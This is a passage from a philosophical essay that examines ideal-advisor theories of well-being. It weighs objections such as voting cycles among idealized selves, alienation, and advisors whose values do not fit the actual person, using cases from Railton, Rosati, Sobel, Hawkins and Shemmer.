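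A subjectivist might reply that the best guide is the ideal self that preserves the most of the actual Greenie. But this is hard to measure, because one ideal self might keep more of her present desires while another keeps the strongest ones. Horne also denies that closeness to her present self gives an ideal self more authority, since all the ideal selves are fully informed versions of Greenie.

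Horne proposes that Greenie should heed the ideal self she would choose to become if she were aware of all the candidates. This is like letting her appoint any trustee she likes, Horne says, who then decides what is best for her. Horne argues that giving Greenie the last word doesn't defeat the purpose of idealization, which was to correct her mistakes, because every candidate is already fully informed and consistent.

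This is an attractive picture of how people make some large decisions, for instance by asking what sort of person they want to be. But Greenie would choose among the candidates with all her current limitations. She might pick the marine biologist because she loves the sea and can't fully imagine being cold and seasick for weeks. The biologist may know about the seasickness and think the life worth it, but Greenie's reason for preferring the biologist to the climate scientist would still rest on a poor forecast. Sobel's argument for idealizing gives no reason to trust such a preference. Greenie at twenty might also choose a different trustee from Greenie at forty, which would bring back the problem of the starting moment.

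### Why voting need not help

Horne also considers giving each idealized self a vote. Suppose a person has three idealized selves who rank careers A, B and C as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | A | B | C |
| Second self | B | C | A |
| Third self | C | A | B |

The first and third selves prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The first and second prefer B to C, so B beats C. The second and third prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each self ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

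Changing the voting rule doesn't settle the choice here. If each self votes only for its favourite, every career gets one vote. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, every career gets three points. Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which career is good for the person.

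Bykvist describes an even more awkward version, in which each self is the one the person would become in one of the careers. The self in career A ranks them C, A, B. The self in career B ranks them A, B, C, and the self in career C ranks them B, C, A. For any two careers, the two selves who would lead those lives agree about which is better, but the result is still a circle.

Weighting the votes by how strongly each self feels might change the result, but then someone would have to compare strength of feeling between selves. Someone would also have to decide which selves can vote. If different orderings of the same experiences produced a hundred slightly different conservationists and one eco-terrorist, it isn't obvious whether the conservationists should have a hundred votes or one.

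Cycles like this needn't be common. Horne expects more extreme selves would often cancel each other out, so a moderate career would win. This is more likely if the selves arrange the careers along a single scale, such as from safest to riskiest, and each prefers careers closer to its own favourite. But people choose careers for many reasons, and Horne doubts that Greenie's options fit on a single scale. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament of a person's selves for a practical purpose, but concede that it may not be adequate as a theory of what value is.

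### Can a theory accept more than one answer?

Some vagueness is acceptable in a theory of a person's good, as it is in a definition of baldness. A reader of Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's objections, adds the example of sentience. A good account of sentience may leave it unclear whether insects are sentient, and an account of well-being may likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked.

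This reply works well for small differences, such as whether Greenie would be slightly better off in one laboratory than another. But the eco-terrorist and the conservationist each have a definite view and completely reject the other's, so theirs isn't a borderline case. The vagueness of "bald" doesn't normally lead well-informed people to such confident and opposite conclusions.

The same reader suggests that when some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. We can tell incomparable lives from equal ones by slightly improving one of them. If law and teaching were exactly equally good for someone, a small pay rise for teachers would make teaching better for her. But if half her informed selves strongly preferred law and half strongly preferred teaching, the pay rise probably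 wouldn't change any of their minds, and neither career would be better for her.

Incomparability suits subjectivists better than objectivists. If the selves' verdicts constitute what is good for her, there may be no further fact to settle their disagreement, whereas if the verdicts only track her good, some of the selves may just be wrong. Incomparability also fits Bykvist's philosopher, since it seems plausible that neither Oxford nor Sweden is the better life for her. It helps less with Paul, because he and the banker he might become disagree about whether the change would be a disaster or a success.

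However, if one dissenting self were enough to make two lives incomparable, almost any two lives might be incomparable, because some order of experiences or some way of resolving conflicts might lead a person to prefer nearly anything. The theorist has to exclude or discount the odder selves, and so needs to know which procedures are legitimate and how much each self should count.

Carlsmith suggests, more hopefully, that the selves may agree on what matters most even if they disagree about the rest. He doubts that many of his own idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If none of the plausible ones would, devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake for him. Reaching this conclusion requires some idea of which selves are plausible, but not a procedure for choosing a single one. Where the selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks people may have to decide which ones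 to heed.

This kind of agreement covers many of the cases that first made idealization attractive. Every informed self of the man with the glass of petrol would want him to put it down, whether that self started from his character at twenty or at sixty. Lonnie's informed selves would probably agree about the milk too. These cases depend on plain facts and on aims that hardly anyone gives up, such as not being in pain. The selves are more likely to disagree about careers, marriage and religion, where a choice can change what the person cares about.

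### When disagreement is harmless

Disagreement among a person's idealized selves does little harm when they all regard the remaining options as good lives. If Greenie's scientist and conservationist each think the other has chosen well, she can follow her inclination or even toss a coin and have no reason to think she made a mistake. The case of Oxford and Sweden is nearly as easy, because the philosopher will be content with her choice either way.

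The indeterminacy is more serious when one self regards as a disaster the life that another regards as the best possible. Paul can't treat business school as a matter of taste, because he could lose the values by which he would judge the result. The indeterminacy also matters when we need the theory to compare people's welfare. We can't use Arneson's measure to compare Paul with anyone else until we know whether his life as a banker counts as 0.3 or 1.

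The danger is greatest when someone else does the idealizing. A parent who wants a daughter to become a doctor could choose whichever starting moment, order of experiences or procedure produces an idealized self who wants that, and then tell her it is what she would want if she knew better. This is a good argument only if her other plausible informed selves would agree. They would probably agree that she shouldn't drink petrol, but if they disagree about whether to become a doctor, the parent can't use them to show that she is wrong to refuse.

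## Why should the actual person care what the idealized self wants?

Suppose the parent is right that every plausible informed version of the daughter would want her to become a doctor. The daughter might still ask why that should matter to her. Those informed versions may not share her tastes, and she is the one who would have to go to medical school.

Philosophers call this worry alienation. It is one of the main reasons to accept an ideal-advisor theory and one of the main objections to such theories. Railton wrote that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what the person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He thought that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Objective-list theories seem to have this problem. If knowledge and friendship are on the list,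 someone could have plenty of both, care about neither, be miserable, and still count as very well off.

A theory based on the person's own desires is less safe than it looks, because Railton's qualification, "at least if he were rational and aware", means that the actual person may never find their supposed good attractive. It is enough that an improved version of them would, and the more the improvement changes someone, the less reassuring this is. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. This being can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. The being tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has just become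 an alien.

### An advisor with different feelings

Rosati turned alienation into an objection to ideal-advisor theories in her 1995 article. As Norlin explains her argument, a person's advisor may need emotional capacities that she lacks to understand her options. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathize with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and it may then want her to be more tactful. If she has little empathy herself, this wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

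The chocolate comparison is a little unfair to Railton. On the advice model, the advisor knows that the actual woman hates chocolate and would choose something else for her. Its empathy is harder to set aside, because empathy affects what the advisor wants from a friendship. Even if the advisor knows that the woman will never miss being closer to her friends, it may still want that closeness for her.

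Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted. Many presumably would. A patient who dreads an operation usually takes notice when he hears that nearly everyone like him was glad to have had it. But he may be treating their views as evidence, because he thinks they found out that the operation was good for them. Enoch made a similar point about couples who rent a cottage before moving to the country. It is less clear that the patient would defer to an informed self if the operation were good for him only because that self wanted it.

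### Martha and the medicine

Beaulieu divides Rosati's argument about authority into two objections. The first is that a full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them, so the account can't properly address what kind of person to be. The second is that becoming fully informed may change a person's motives, and judgments based on the new motives may then have no authority for her as she is. For the advisor's verdict to have authority, the person needs some reason to accept the changes that produced the advisor.

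A case from Hawkins (2019), *Internalism and Prudential Value*, helps to show what this means. Martha is an artist who suffers regular bouts of serious depression and rightly suspects that they improve her art. She could take a medicine that would end them, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her much less creative. She could then have healthy relationships, which her depressions now make impossible, and succeed at other things she would find just as gratifying. Hawkins stipulates that the best life open to Martha is one with the medicine. Even so, when Martha is well and knows what that life would be like, she may not want to take the medicine, especially if she can't identify with the woman she would become.

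Suppose Martha's advisor has experienced these relationships and cares less about painting as a result. It wants her to take the medicine. Martha can object that it wants this only because it no longer loves painting as she does. The advisor's greater knowledge doesn't answer her objection, because it lost some of its love for painting while learning about other things, not by discovering that painting was worthless.

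A second Martha might spend just as much time in the studio but wish she didn't. She is ashamed of cancelling on her friends, and her ideal is to be someone they can rely on, although her strongest desire on most days, like the first Martha's, is still to paint. Her advisor recommends the same medicine, but she has a reason of her own to welcome the change that produced the advisor, and so a reason to accept the recommendation that the first Martha lacks.

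Beaulieu replies that a personal ideal is part of someone's motivational system. The second Martha's shame and her wish to be different are motives too, so a theory that idealizes all her motives can distinguish her from the first Martha. This seems to answer the first part of Rosati's argument well, but it leaves open how much the ideal should count. If motives count only by their strength, the second Martha's desire to paint may still outweigh her ideal.

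Beaulieu replies to the second part that the changes are beneficial. This is unlikely to persuade the first Martha, because caring less about painting is a loss by her present standards.

### Two-tier internalism

Rosati did not conclude that only present desires matter. She accepts internalism about personal good, the claim that nothing is good for a person unless they could, in suitable conditions, care about it. The difficulty is to say which conditions are suitable, since hypnosis or brain surgery might make someone care about almost anything. In a 1996 article she proposed a test with two parts, which she called two-tier internalism. In Hawkins's statement of it, the medicine is good for Martha only if both of these are true:

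1. Under ideal conditions for judging her own good, Martha would want her actual self to take it, when she considered her actual situation as someone about to enter it.
2. Under ordinary optimal conditions, Martha cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

Ordinary optimal conditions are the ones most people are in most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or intensely emotional. So Martha's indifference might count against the medicine when she is well, but not when she is depressed.

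The first condition is close to Railton's formula, and the second adds a link to the actual person. Martha needn't want the medicine or even have heard of it. But she must care enough about what her advisor wants that, if she learned her advisor favoured the medicine, she would feel at least some inclination to take it. The test also partly answers Enoch's question of why anyone should idealize, because the person already cares about what she would want in the ideal conditions, while hardly anyone cares in this way about what they would want in arbitrary conditions, such as on Tuesdays.

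Hawkins doubts that any conditions could pass both parts of the test. The conditions would have to lead people reliably to what is good for them, and everyone who was awake, sober and calm would have to respect those conditions. But people disagree about when to trust their own judgement. Hawkins borrows Guy Fletcher's example of Maud, a religious ascetic who thinks pleasure comes from the devil. Martha might trust the views she would hold after trying both lives, while Maud might trust only those she would hold after a month of fasting and prayer.

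A theorist could let each person choose the conditions. Hawkins replies that the conditions Martha chooses might not reveal her good. A subjectivist might answer that there is no fact about Martha's good independent of her judgement, but would then find it hard to explain why Maud is wrong if she ends her fast more convinced than ever that she ought to be miserable.

### Responding to the goods one has

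Hawkins proposes a simpler kind of internalism. She gives the example of Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, is left depressed and drained by it, and values it only for the pay. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now, whatever an advisor might want for her.

Hawkins distinguishes goods that a person already has, which she calls realized, from goods that are merely possible. Only realized goods have to connect with the person's psychology. If Samia is aware of something, it can be intrinsically good for her now only if she responds to it positively or has an ongoing positive engagement with it, as people can with a long marriage they value without thinking about it every minute. If she is unaware of it, it can be good for her only if she would have responded positively had she been aware of it. For instance, a reader in another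 country might be enjoying one of her articles, and she would be pleased to know. To apply this test, we only have to imagine Samia knowing one more thing, so we don't need an advisor who has lived as both a sailor and a nun.

Possible goods don't have to motivate anyone in advance. The medicine can be a good choice for Martha because she would value her new relationships once she had them, even though the thought of them doesn't motivate her now. Similarly, if pleasure is what makes a life go well, Maud's best choice may be to start changing her religious beliefs, but telling her how much pleasure this would bring is unlikely to tempt her. Hawkins allows that people may always be motivated by what they *believe* is good for them. But that wouldn't motivate Maud, who knows how much pleasure she would have but doesn't believe it would be good for her.

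The distinction also shows how full-information accounts could fail. Someone might get exactly what her informed self wanted for her and find no value in it. Hawkins thinks defenders of these accounts would consider this a failure, and that they disagree with their critics only about whether it would happen. Railton's defenders can say that a competent advisor would foresee the disappointment and recommend something else. That is probably true in most cases, but Railton's formula doesn't require the advisor to care how the actual person will respond.

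Hawkins considers the objection that a severely depressed man may be unable to respond positively to anything, yet his family's love is surely still good for him. She accepts that, on her view, their love isn't intrinsically good for him at that time. His family still have strong reasons to support him, because their support may lead him to treatment and may eventually get through to him. She adds that depression is bad partly because it cuts people off from good things in this way. This explanation is reasonable, although some people will still feel that his family's love matters to the man himself.

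Hawkins's proposal does less to answer Rosati's original question. If the medicine made Martha enjoy her new life, that life would pass Hawkins's test. So would banking for Paul, the artist who would come to love it, and even the contented addict's life. Hawkins offers the test only as a necessary condition, so she needn't say that the addict is well off. But the test doesn't settle whether a person's responses after a great change should outweigh her current ones. Hawkins relies on an account of which life contains the most good overall, whereas Rosati was asking what could make such an account matter to Martha.

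### A smaller claim about taste

Sobel finds Railton's remark about alienation compelling but doesn't think subjectivists can use it as a premise, because it begs the question against many reasonable views. He defends a weaker principle, the Minimal Resonance Constraint, which covers only matters of mere taste, where someone chooses a thing solely because it pleases them. In such cases, an option benefits a person only if they like or favour it, at least if they are rational and aware. If a man has worn both flannel and cotton pyjamas and prefers flannel, an advisor who told him cotton was better for him would have misunderstood the question, which is about what pleases him.

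This is hard to deny, and Sobel thinks that those who do usually have other matters in mind. They may be thinking of Derek Parfit's example of someone who, even after flawless deliberation, has no desire to avoid future agony, or of Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent anorexic who can't stand the idea of being plump enough to stay alive. Sobel argues that such cases have no bearing on the choice of pyjamas. They do make it harder to extend the principle to the rest of a person's good, as a subjectivist eventually must. Martha's decision is nothing like choosing pyjamas, so the weaker principle can't settle it either.

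Sobel also disagrees with Rosati about who has to approve of the idealization. He wants a procedure that brings out what a person really cares about, but he doesn't think everyone has to agree that it does, because people can be mistaken about their own concerns. On this view, the first Martha would be wrong to dismiss her advisor if it wanted what she wants and only understood the options better. It would be much harder to call her wrong if the advisor had lost her love of painting during idealization, since that love seems to be one of the concerns the procedure was meant to bring out.

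### The case against internalism

Sarch (2011), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that we should not believe internalism. Sarch concentrates on Rosati's defence of the view and contends that none of her five independent arguments for it succeeds. Sarch agrees that Rosati had good reasons to think two-tier internalism the best formulation, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it. Hawkins points out that Sarch does not consider a requirement like her own, which applies only to goods a person already has.

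Hedonism could conflict with the test. If pleasure is good for everyone, it is good for Maud. But if Maud, when calm and sober, doesn't care what a better-informed Maud would want, the test implies that pleasure isn't good for her. Railton's theory has a similar problem. It meets the first condition more or less by definition, but a definition can't guarantee that people care what their informed selves would want, because that depends on the people.

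Adding the second condition to the definition would have an absurd result. A thing would be good for someone only if their informed self would want it for them *and* they care what that self would want. Some people don't care, and if the man with the glass of petrol were one of them, putting the glass down would not be good for him on this definition.

Hawkins reports that Dorsey thinks internalists need a substantive reason for their view because too many intuitions count against it. Hawkins believes Dorsey overstates the problem, since people who find internalism compelling are rarely moved by the supposed counterexamples. This may be true, but it gives the other side no reason to change their minds. The petrol case suggests that each side is right about something. A person's indifference to information can't make petrol good for him. But it is also hard to believe that Samia's life is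 going better because of work that means nothing to her.

Someone can reject ideal-advisor theories and still accept internalism. Rosati later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare. This is consistent with internalism, which holds that something is good for a person only if they care about it. It doesn't follow that their caring is what makes it good. Shelly Kagan has explored a view of this kind, on which friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they enjoy it.

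### David and the music festival again

Zhuang makes a version of the alienation charge in the last part of the trilemma about David, the traveller who doesn't know about the music festival near his apartment. Zhuang objects that if David's advisor would want him to go only because the *idealized* David would love music, this gives no reason to the actual David, who may feel nothing for music. Even an idealized fan might enjoy the atmosphere of concerts more than the music.

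Zhuang's objection adds little to Rosati's. The David who feels nothing for music is in the same position as the woman who hates chocolate, and Rosati also explains that the advisor's wishes would have some authority if the actual person cared about them. David has no feeling for music now, but Zhuang is too quick to conclude from this that the festival wouldn't be good for him. On Hawkins's view, it matters how he would respond once he was there. If he would be delighted by the second song, going might be an excellent choice, even if nothing could persuade him of this beforehand.

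Zhuang makes a more useful point about Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller. Nearly everyone shares Lonnie's interest in health, and Zhuang thinks this interest, more than the theory, makes his advisor's verdict seem authoritative. The theory has to justify that authority without such an interest when an advisor recommends something for its own sake to a person who doesn't yet care about it.

Shemmer proposes keeping the advisor closer to the person by limiting what it can want to what it could reliably explain to them. An informed advisor can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for them to have, so the person must have some rational way to acquire it. Martha's advisor could want her to want the medicine only if it could explain to her, as she is now, why the relationships would be worth having.

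That would make the advice much less alien, though whether the person could act on it is a separate problem. But it would also bring back some of the limits that idealization was supposed to remove. The young man in the monastery may be unable to understand the appeal of life as a cook, however patiently someone explains it. His advisor then couldn't reasonably want him to want that life, even if he would love it.

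### Deferring and deciding

Carlsmith has another complaint, which applies even to people who are happy to defer to their idealized selves. Borrowing from the philosopher Ruth Chang, he distinguishes passive ethics, in which a person tries to recognize and conform to a standard, from active ethics, in which the person helps create the standard by choosing. People who believe in independent values are passive towards those values. Carlsmith thinks many subjectivists are just as passive, except that they try to conform to a hypothetical version of themselves.

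To illustrate the problem, he considers the rule that you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Suppose you acquire full information and ask what you should do. Under the rule, you should do whatever you would do in this situation. But you are already in this situation, and what you would do is try to follow the rule. The rule gives no answer until you make up your mind, and it can't help you do that.

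Carlsmith acknowledges that this circle needn't arise if the theory appeals to desires, because people can find themselves wanting something without having decided to. Railton's advisor has wants, so his theory may avoid it. But the difficulty can return if the advisor's wants conflict. Suppose Martha's advisor fully appreciates both painting and friendship and is as torn between them as the second Martha is. It has nothing left to learn, so it would have to decide which mattered more to it. It is unclear why its decision should count for more than hers, provided she understands the options well enough.

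A friend of Carlsmith's was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was assuming he would have to accept the villain's values. If he would become such a person under certain conditions, that is only a fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith therefore suggests treating idealized selves as candidate advisors, whom people may trust to different degrees. A reader of the essay added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring. On that view, the second Martha, who is torn, has more reason to listen to an advisor than the first, who knows what she wants to be.

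Carlsmith is writing about what people should value in general, and a person's own good seems less open to choice. Martha can make painting matter more in her life by devoting herself to it, but she can't decide that loneliness won't hurt. Carlsmith says choices of the creative kind are in a sense infallible, and admits he has no worked-out account of how they could avoid being arbitrary. If Martha refuses the medicine and spends the next ten years wishing she had taken it, most people would say she chose badly for herself. Her advisor could have warned her about those years. But if she had understood the warning, chosen painting anyway and never regretted it, her advisor's preference for a different choice would be a weak reason for saying she was wrong.

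## Can an idealized self give advice that does not fit the actual one?

Railton asked what an informed self would want for the actual person, so that differences between the two wouldn't make the advice unsuitable. But an advisor can know about a difference and still respond to it badly. An advisor used to a much richer existence might look down on the actual person's life. It might want them to have a desire they could never reasonably come to have, or recommend a life they could not enjoy or sustain.

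### Better off dead

One of Sobel's 1994 objections was that the advisor might want the actual person dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain that an idealized self that has experienced something close to perfection might conclude that its actual counterpart is so limited that it would be better off dead. They compare this to how we might view our own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might be unable to judge that life fairly because we would keep comparing it with the one we had before.

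Sobel objects that the advisor might recommend death for a person whose life is going well enough, just because the advisor's own life is so much better. The objection doesn't apply to every recommendation of death, since death may be the better outcome for someone with a painful terminal illness.

*Against utilitarianism* dismisses the worry as obviously anthropomorphic, because it treats an ideal judge as if it had human failings. But Railton's advisor is a version of a particular human being, and humans do make such comparisons. Each human reaction that a theorist removes from the advisor makes it less like the person it advises.

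This kind of distortion needn't affect every recommendation. If the advisor undervalues all the lives open to someone by the same amount, it will still rank them correctly. It goes wrong when it compares an ordinary life with death, or decides what risks are worth taking. Suppose death is worth 0, a woman's present life 60, and a life with the advisor's powers 100. An operation has a one-in-five chance of giving her those powers and will otherwise kill her. Its expected value is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 60, so she should refuse. But an advisor who thinks her present life is worth only 10 would want her to go ahead.

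The natural reply is that the advisor must judge a life by what it is like for the person living it. The woman hasn't had an accident and doesn't spend her days missing powers she never had. If the advisor imagines that she does, its forecast is wrong. Sobel's argument for idealizing already requires accurate forecasts, so correcting this one doesn't add a separate standard of what is good for her.

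But the advisor could also forecast correctly. It could know how much she enjoys her work and her friends and still think such a life too small to be worth having. To rule out this judgment, the theorist has to tell the advisor how to weigh what it knows, perhaps by giving her satisfactions as much weight as she does. Her own attitude to her life then determines how good it is, and the advisor only reports it. Heathwood and Bykvist could accept that result, but their theories don't need an advisor.

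Calling an idealized advisor's verdict biased suggests that there is a separate standard to judge it by. Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish a person's absolute level of well-being from her level relative to the advisor's. But if the advisor's verdict constitutes her good, there is no absolute level for the verdict to get wrong. If the verdict only tracks her good, the advisor can be mistaken, but the theorist has to explain what the advisor is mistaken about.

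A reader of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggested choosing the criteria in advance so that the advisor's contempt couldn't affect the result. A person might settle on a weighted average of long life, happiness, having children and influence on the world, score each possible life, and choose from the top ten. Another reader replied that someone who already had such a formula wouldn't need to idealize. That seems right, and the formula would also preserve any mistakes the person made in choosing it.

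*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* discusses Rupina, who has dementia, and argues that the best thing for her is to receive antibiotics and go on living. Beneficence never gives us a reason to do something merely because it would improve a person's life as a whole. Rupina's case differs from Sobel's because she has lost powers she once had, whereas the actual person in Sobel's case never had the advisor's powers. But if an unfavourable comparison with her earlier years doesn't make death good for Rupina, it is hard to see why a comparison with a hypothetical self should make it good for anyone else.

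### Four ways to read Railton's formula

An advisor without contempt still has to work out what to want for someone else, given what it wants for itself. Shemmer thinks Railton's formula hides this step. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that is evidence of John's goals, not of what is good for the neighbour. An advisor that wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person may simply want that person to suffer.

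Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is trying to define. We could instead tell the advisor to recommend whatever it likes, except things the actual person wouldn't enjoy, such as fine wine for someone with an untrained palate. Shemmer objects that this exception relies on the notion of pleasure, which a desire theory also has to explain.

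So Shemmer looks for requirements that don't mention the person's good. The advisor must have good reasons for what it wants, and its wants must lead to a definite answer. It must also respect the person's autonomy. At a minimum, someone the person reasonably trusts must be able to understand the justification for its advice. Shemmer then tests four readings of Railton's formula.

On the simplest reading, the advisor considers the person's situation and wants them to have a certain desire. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is really bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His advisor wants him to want to leave it. But he wanted to drink it a moment ago and has learned nothing since, so nothing would explain the new desire. Shemmer thinks it would usually be crazy to want such a break in someone's psychology. Shemmer argues that this matters even though nobody is going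 to carry out the advisor's wishes, because those wishes define what is good for the man and so have to make sense before we know what is good for him.

This seems a little unfair to Railton, because a sensible advisor would want the man to find out what was in the glass and lose his desire as a result. Shemmer accepts that the advisor could want the man to be better informed, but points out that the man already wants that.

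On another reading, the advisor imagines that the actual person knows everything the advisor knows. The man would then have a reason not to want the lemonade. But he would also be the same as his advisor, so whatever was good for the advisor would be good for him. The theory would again imply that the labourer whose informed self enjoys mathematics should spend his afternoon proving theorems.

On a more modest reading, the advisor imagines only that the person has learned what it wants for them. Someone who trusted their advisor might then naturally come to share its wishes. But this reading doesn't limit what the advisor can wish for. Shemmer imagines an informed self that has converted to a religion, which the facts permitted but didn't require. This informed self wants the actual person to convert too, though converting just because it wants them to would be unreasonable.

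Shemmer's preferred reading adds the limit mentioned earlier, that the person must have a rational way to acquire the desire. When they learn what the advisor wants for them, they or someone they could trust must be able to understand the justification. The man with the glass of petrol meets this condition, because he could check what was in the glass and would rather not die.

### What an advisor could not justify

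Many recommendations fail this test. Suppose a woman has eaten only chocolate ice cream, while her advisor has also tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer regards the advisor's preference as merely an effect of tasting vanilla. The preference doesn't show that vanilla would serve any aim the woman already has, so it can't justify the advice to her.

Even the advisor's claim that something would serve one of the person's existing aims may be impossible to check. For example, the advisor might report that eating mango produces exactly the delight she once got from an ice cream and would like to feel again, but nobody can compare the two feelings. The advisor's tastes may also keep changing as it gains experience, and if its advice changed with them, there would be no definite answer about what was good for her. Shemmer concludes that the advice must rest on the person's present aims, or aims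 she should have, and on publicly available information about how to achieve them.

Shemmer admits that this conflicts with ordinary judgements about what is good for people. A man in the mood for an action film sees the latest Bond film. It is a perfectly good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. A drama would have been better for him. But according to Shemmer, his advisor couldn't have justified recommending one, because nothing the man could have learned beforehand would have required him to change his mind. We must therefore give up either the theory or these ordinary judgements.

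I think this is too pessimistic about films. The man presumably wants to enjoy his evening, so if he left the last four action films wishing he had seen something else, a friend could reasonably suggest the drama. Shemmer rejects appeals to a general desire for pleasure as circular, because desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. But a theorist who wants only to explain a person's good can treat pleasure as a psychological fact. Good evidence that someone would enjoy vanilla could then justify recommending it.

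Such evidence won't help when someone has reasons of their own to reject it. Shemmer describes a man who hates gay people, liberals and intellectuals. His informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, and now respects gay people, wants to move to San Francisco, and thinks prejudice is keeping the actual man from being happy. The actual man would conclude that his informed self had lost its mind, and that anyone who agreed with it was lying or perverted. The informed self therefore can't justify its advice to him, and on Shemmer's reading it can't reasonably want him to change.

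In the reverse case, a gay man's informed self tries a relationship with a woman and comes to find homosexuality disgusting. It wants him to start changing his desires, and says he would feel a delight that he has felt before and wants to repeat. Since nobody can verify that claim, Shemmer's test rules out the advice. The same test also rules out a tolerant advisor's advice to the bigot.

### A life of scholarship

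A different problem arises when the idealized self has capacities the actual person lacks. Suppose Tom drives a delivery van and can't concentrate on a book for more than twenty minutes. His informed self can read all day, has spent years in archives, and thinks there is no better life than a historian's.

On the example model, Tom should do what his informed self would want to do in his place, so he should become a historian. This is clearly bad advice, because Tom concentrates too poorly to do the reading. The advice model does better because the advisor knows this, can foresee that Tom would abandon his thesis, and will probably want him to do something else.

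The answer is less certain if Tom could do the work but would never enjoy it. With enough discipline, he might write a respectable book about canal tolls and be bored the whole time. His advisor might know how bored he would be but care so much about history that it still thinks the book worthwhile. Railton recognized that an advisor may be unable to set its own desires aside, and his formula doesn't require Tom to enjoy the life his advisor recommends.

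On Shemmer's preferred reading, the advisor can't recommend the book unless it would serve some aim that Tom has or should have. The advisor can also correct an unrealistic ambition on this reading. If Tom dreamed of becoming a professor because he imagined he would love the work, evidence about his concentration and boredom might justify advising him to give up the dream.

But suppose Tom could learn to concentrate after a year of practice that he would hate, and would then love historical research for the rest of his life. Railton's advisor knows what Tom could become and might well recommend the year. Shemmer's advisor could recommend it only if Tom's aims justified it, for example if he wants to find out what happened to his grandfather in the war or to have more interesting work. If he has no such aim, the advisor can't reasonably want him to start, even though he would later be very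 glad he had.

### Deficiencies of horizon

Tom may be happy driving his van, but keeping the idealized self close to the actual one is more dangerous when a person's outlook keeps them in a miserable life. In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Hawkins calls limits on people's ability to see their circumstances as they are "deficiencies of horizon". These limits may come from their surroundings or their psychology.

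One example is Celie, from Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*. Her stepfather abuses her and forces her to marry a man who beats her, works her like a slave and tells her she is stupid and ugly. She wants the beatings to stop, but has come to believe that someone like her can't expect much from life. She eventually leaves, largely because she befriends two women who refuse to put up with such treatment.

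An informed Celie would know that she was intelligent, that people could love her, and that she had a talent for sewing. Hawkins doubts that this knowledge would be enough to give her a sense of self-worth, which is partly a matter of feeling. Many talented people spend years in therapy trying to recover it despite their successes. Celie's informed self might recognize that other lives were happier but still feel unworthy of them, and would then be unlikely to give her good advice.

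Values can limit people in a similar way. Hawkins develops the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who believes that women should obey men. She is lonely, and she is undernourished because the men in her community eat first. If her belief in obedience depended on thinking women less intelligent, the facts might change her mind, but it needn't depend on that. Full information might just show her that she would have to give up obedience to live more pleasantly, and she might decide that a more pleasant life wasn't worth that.

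The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to handle such cases by counting only values that are authentically the person's own. Hawkins considers John Christman's test of whether someone would have resisted acquiring a value if they had paid attention to how they acquired it. The test sometimes works. In Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, set in the 1930s, a man tells a Hindu widow that the rules confining widows exist to save their families money. She is shocked but begins to question her values. But the housewife may have trusted her parents and teachers as a child and had no reason to resist what they taught her.

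A person's low opinion of themselves may also come from their own temperament. In Hawkins's retelling of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, Quoyle is a boy who is unusually sensitive to rejection. His parents admire good-looking, assertive people, while he is awkward and shy. He adopts their standards to win their approval, fails to meet them, and comes to despise himself. This makes him easy to exploit for the woman he marries, who steals from him and openly takes lovers. Nobody has brainwashed Quoyle, and his low opinion of himself comes partly from his own nature, so it is hard to call it inauthentic.

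A theorist could give Quoyle's advisor more self-esteem, but would have to decide how much. Hawkins points out that we largely judge whether someone has enough self-esteem by whether they make good choices. If we kept raising the advisor's self-esteem until the advisor wanted Quoyle to leave his wife, we would be assuming that he ought to leave her.

### Fit and correction

An ideal advisor who keeps the person's values may repeat their mistakes, while one with different values can correct more of those mistakes but may recommend a life that suits somebody else. Subjectivists can't avoid this trade-off by having the advisor keep only the person's good values, because they have no independent standard for identifying them.

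This problem is much less serious for capacities than for values. Tom's advisor can plan around his poor concentration without sharing it. But an advisor needs some values to want anything. If Quoyle's advisor uses his values, it may want him to stay with his wife. If it uses others, the theorist has to explain why those values should determine what is good for Quoyle.

Sometimes the person already has a desire the advisor can appeal to. Celie wants the beatings to stop, and the evidence that she could support herself would justify telling her to leave. Even if she couldn't believe this about herself, a friend she trusted could believe it about her. So the advice passes Shemmer's strict test, although an advisor who felt as worthless as Celie does might not want to give it.

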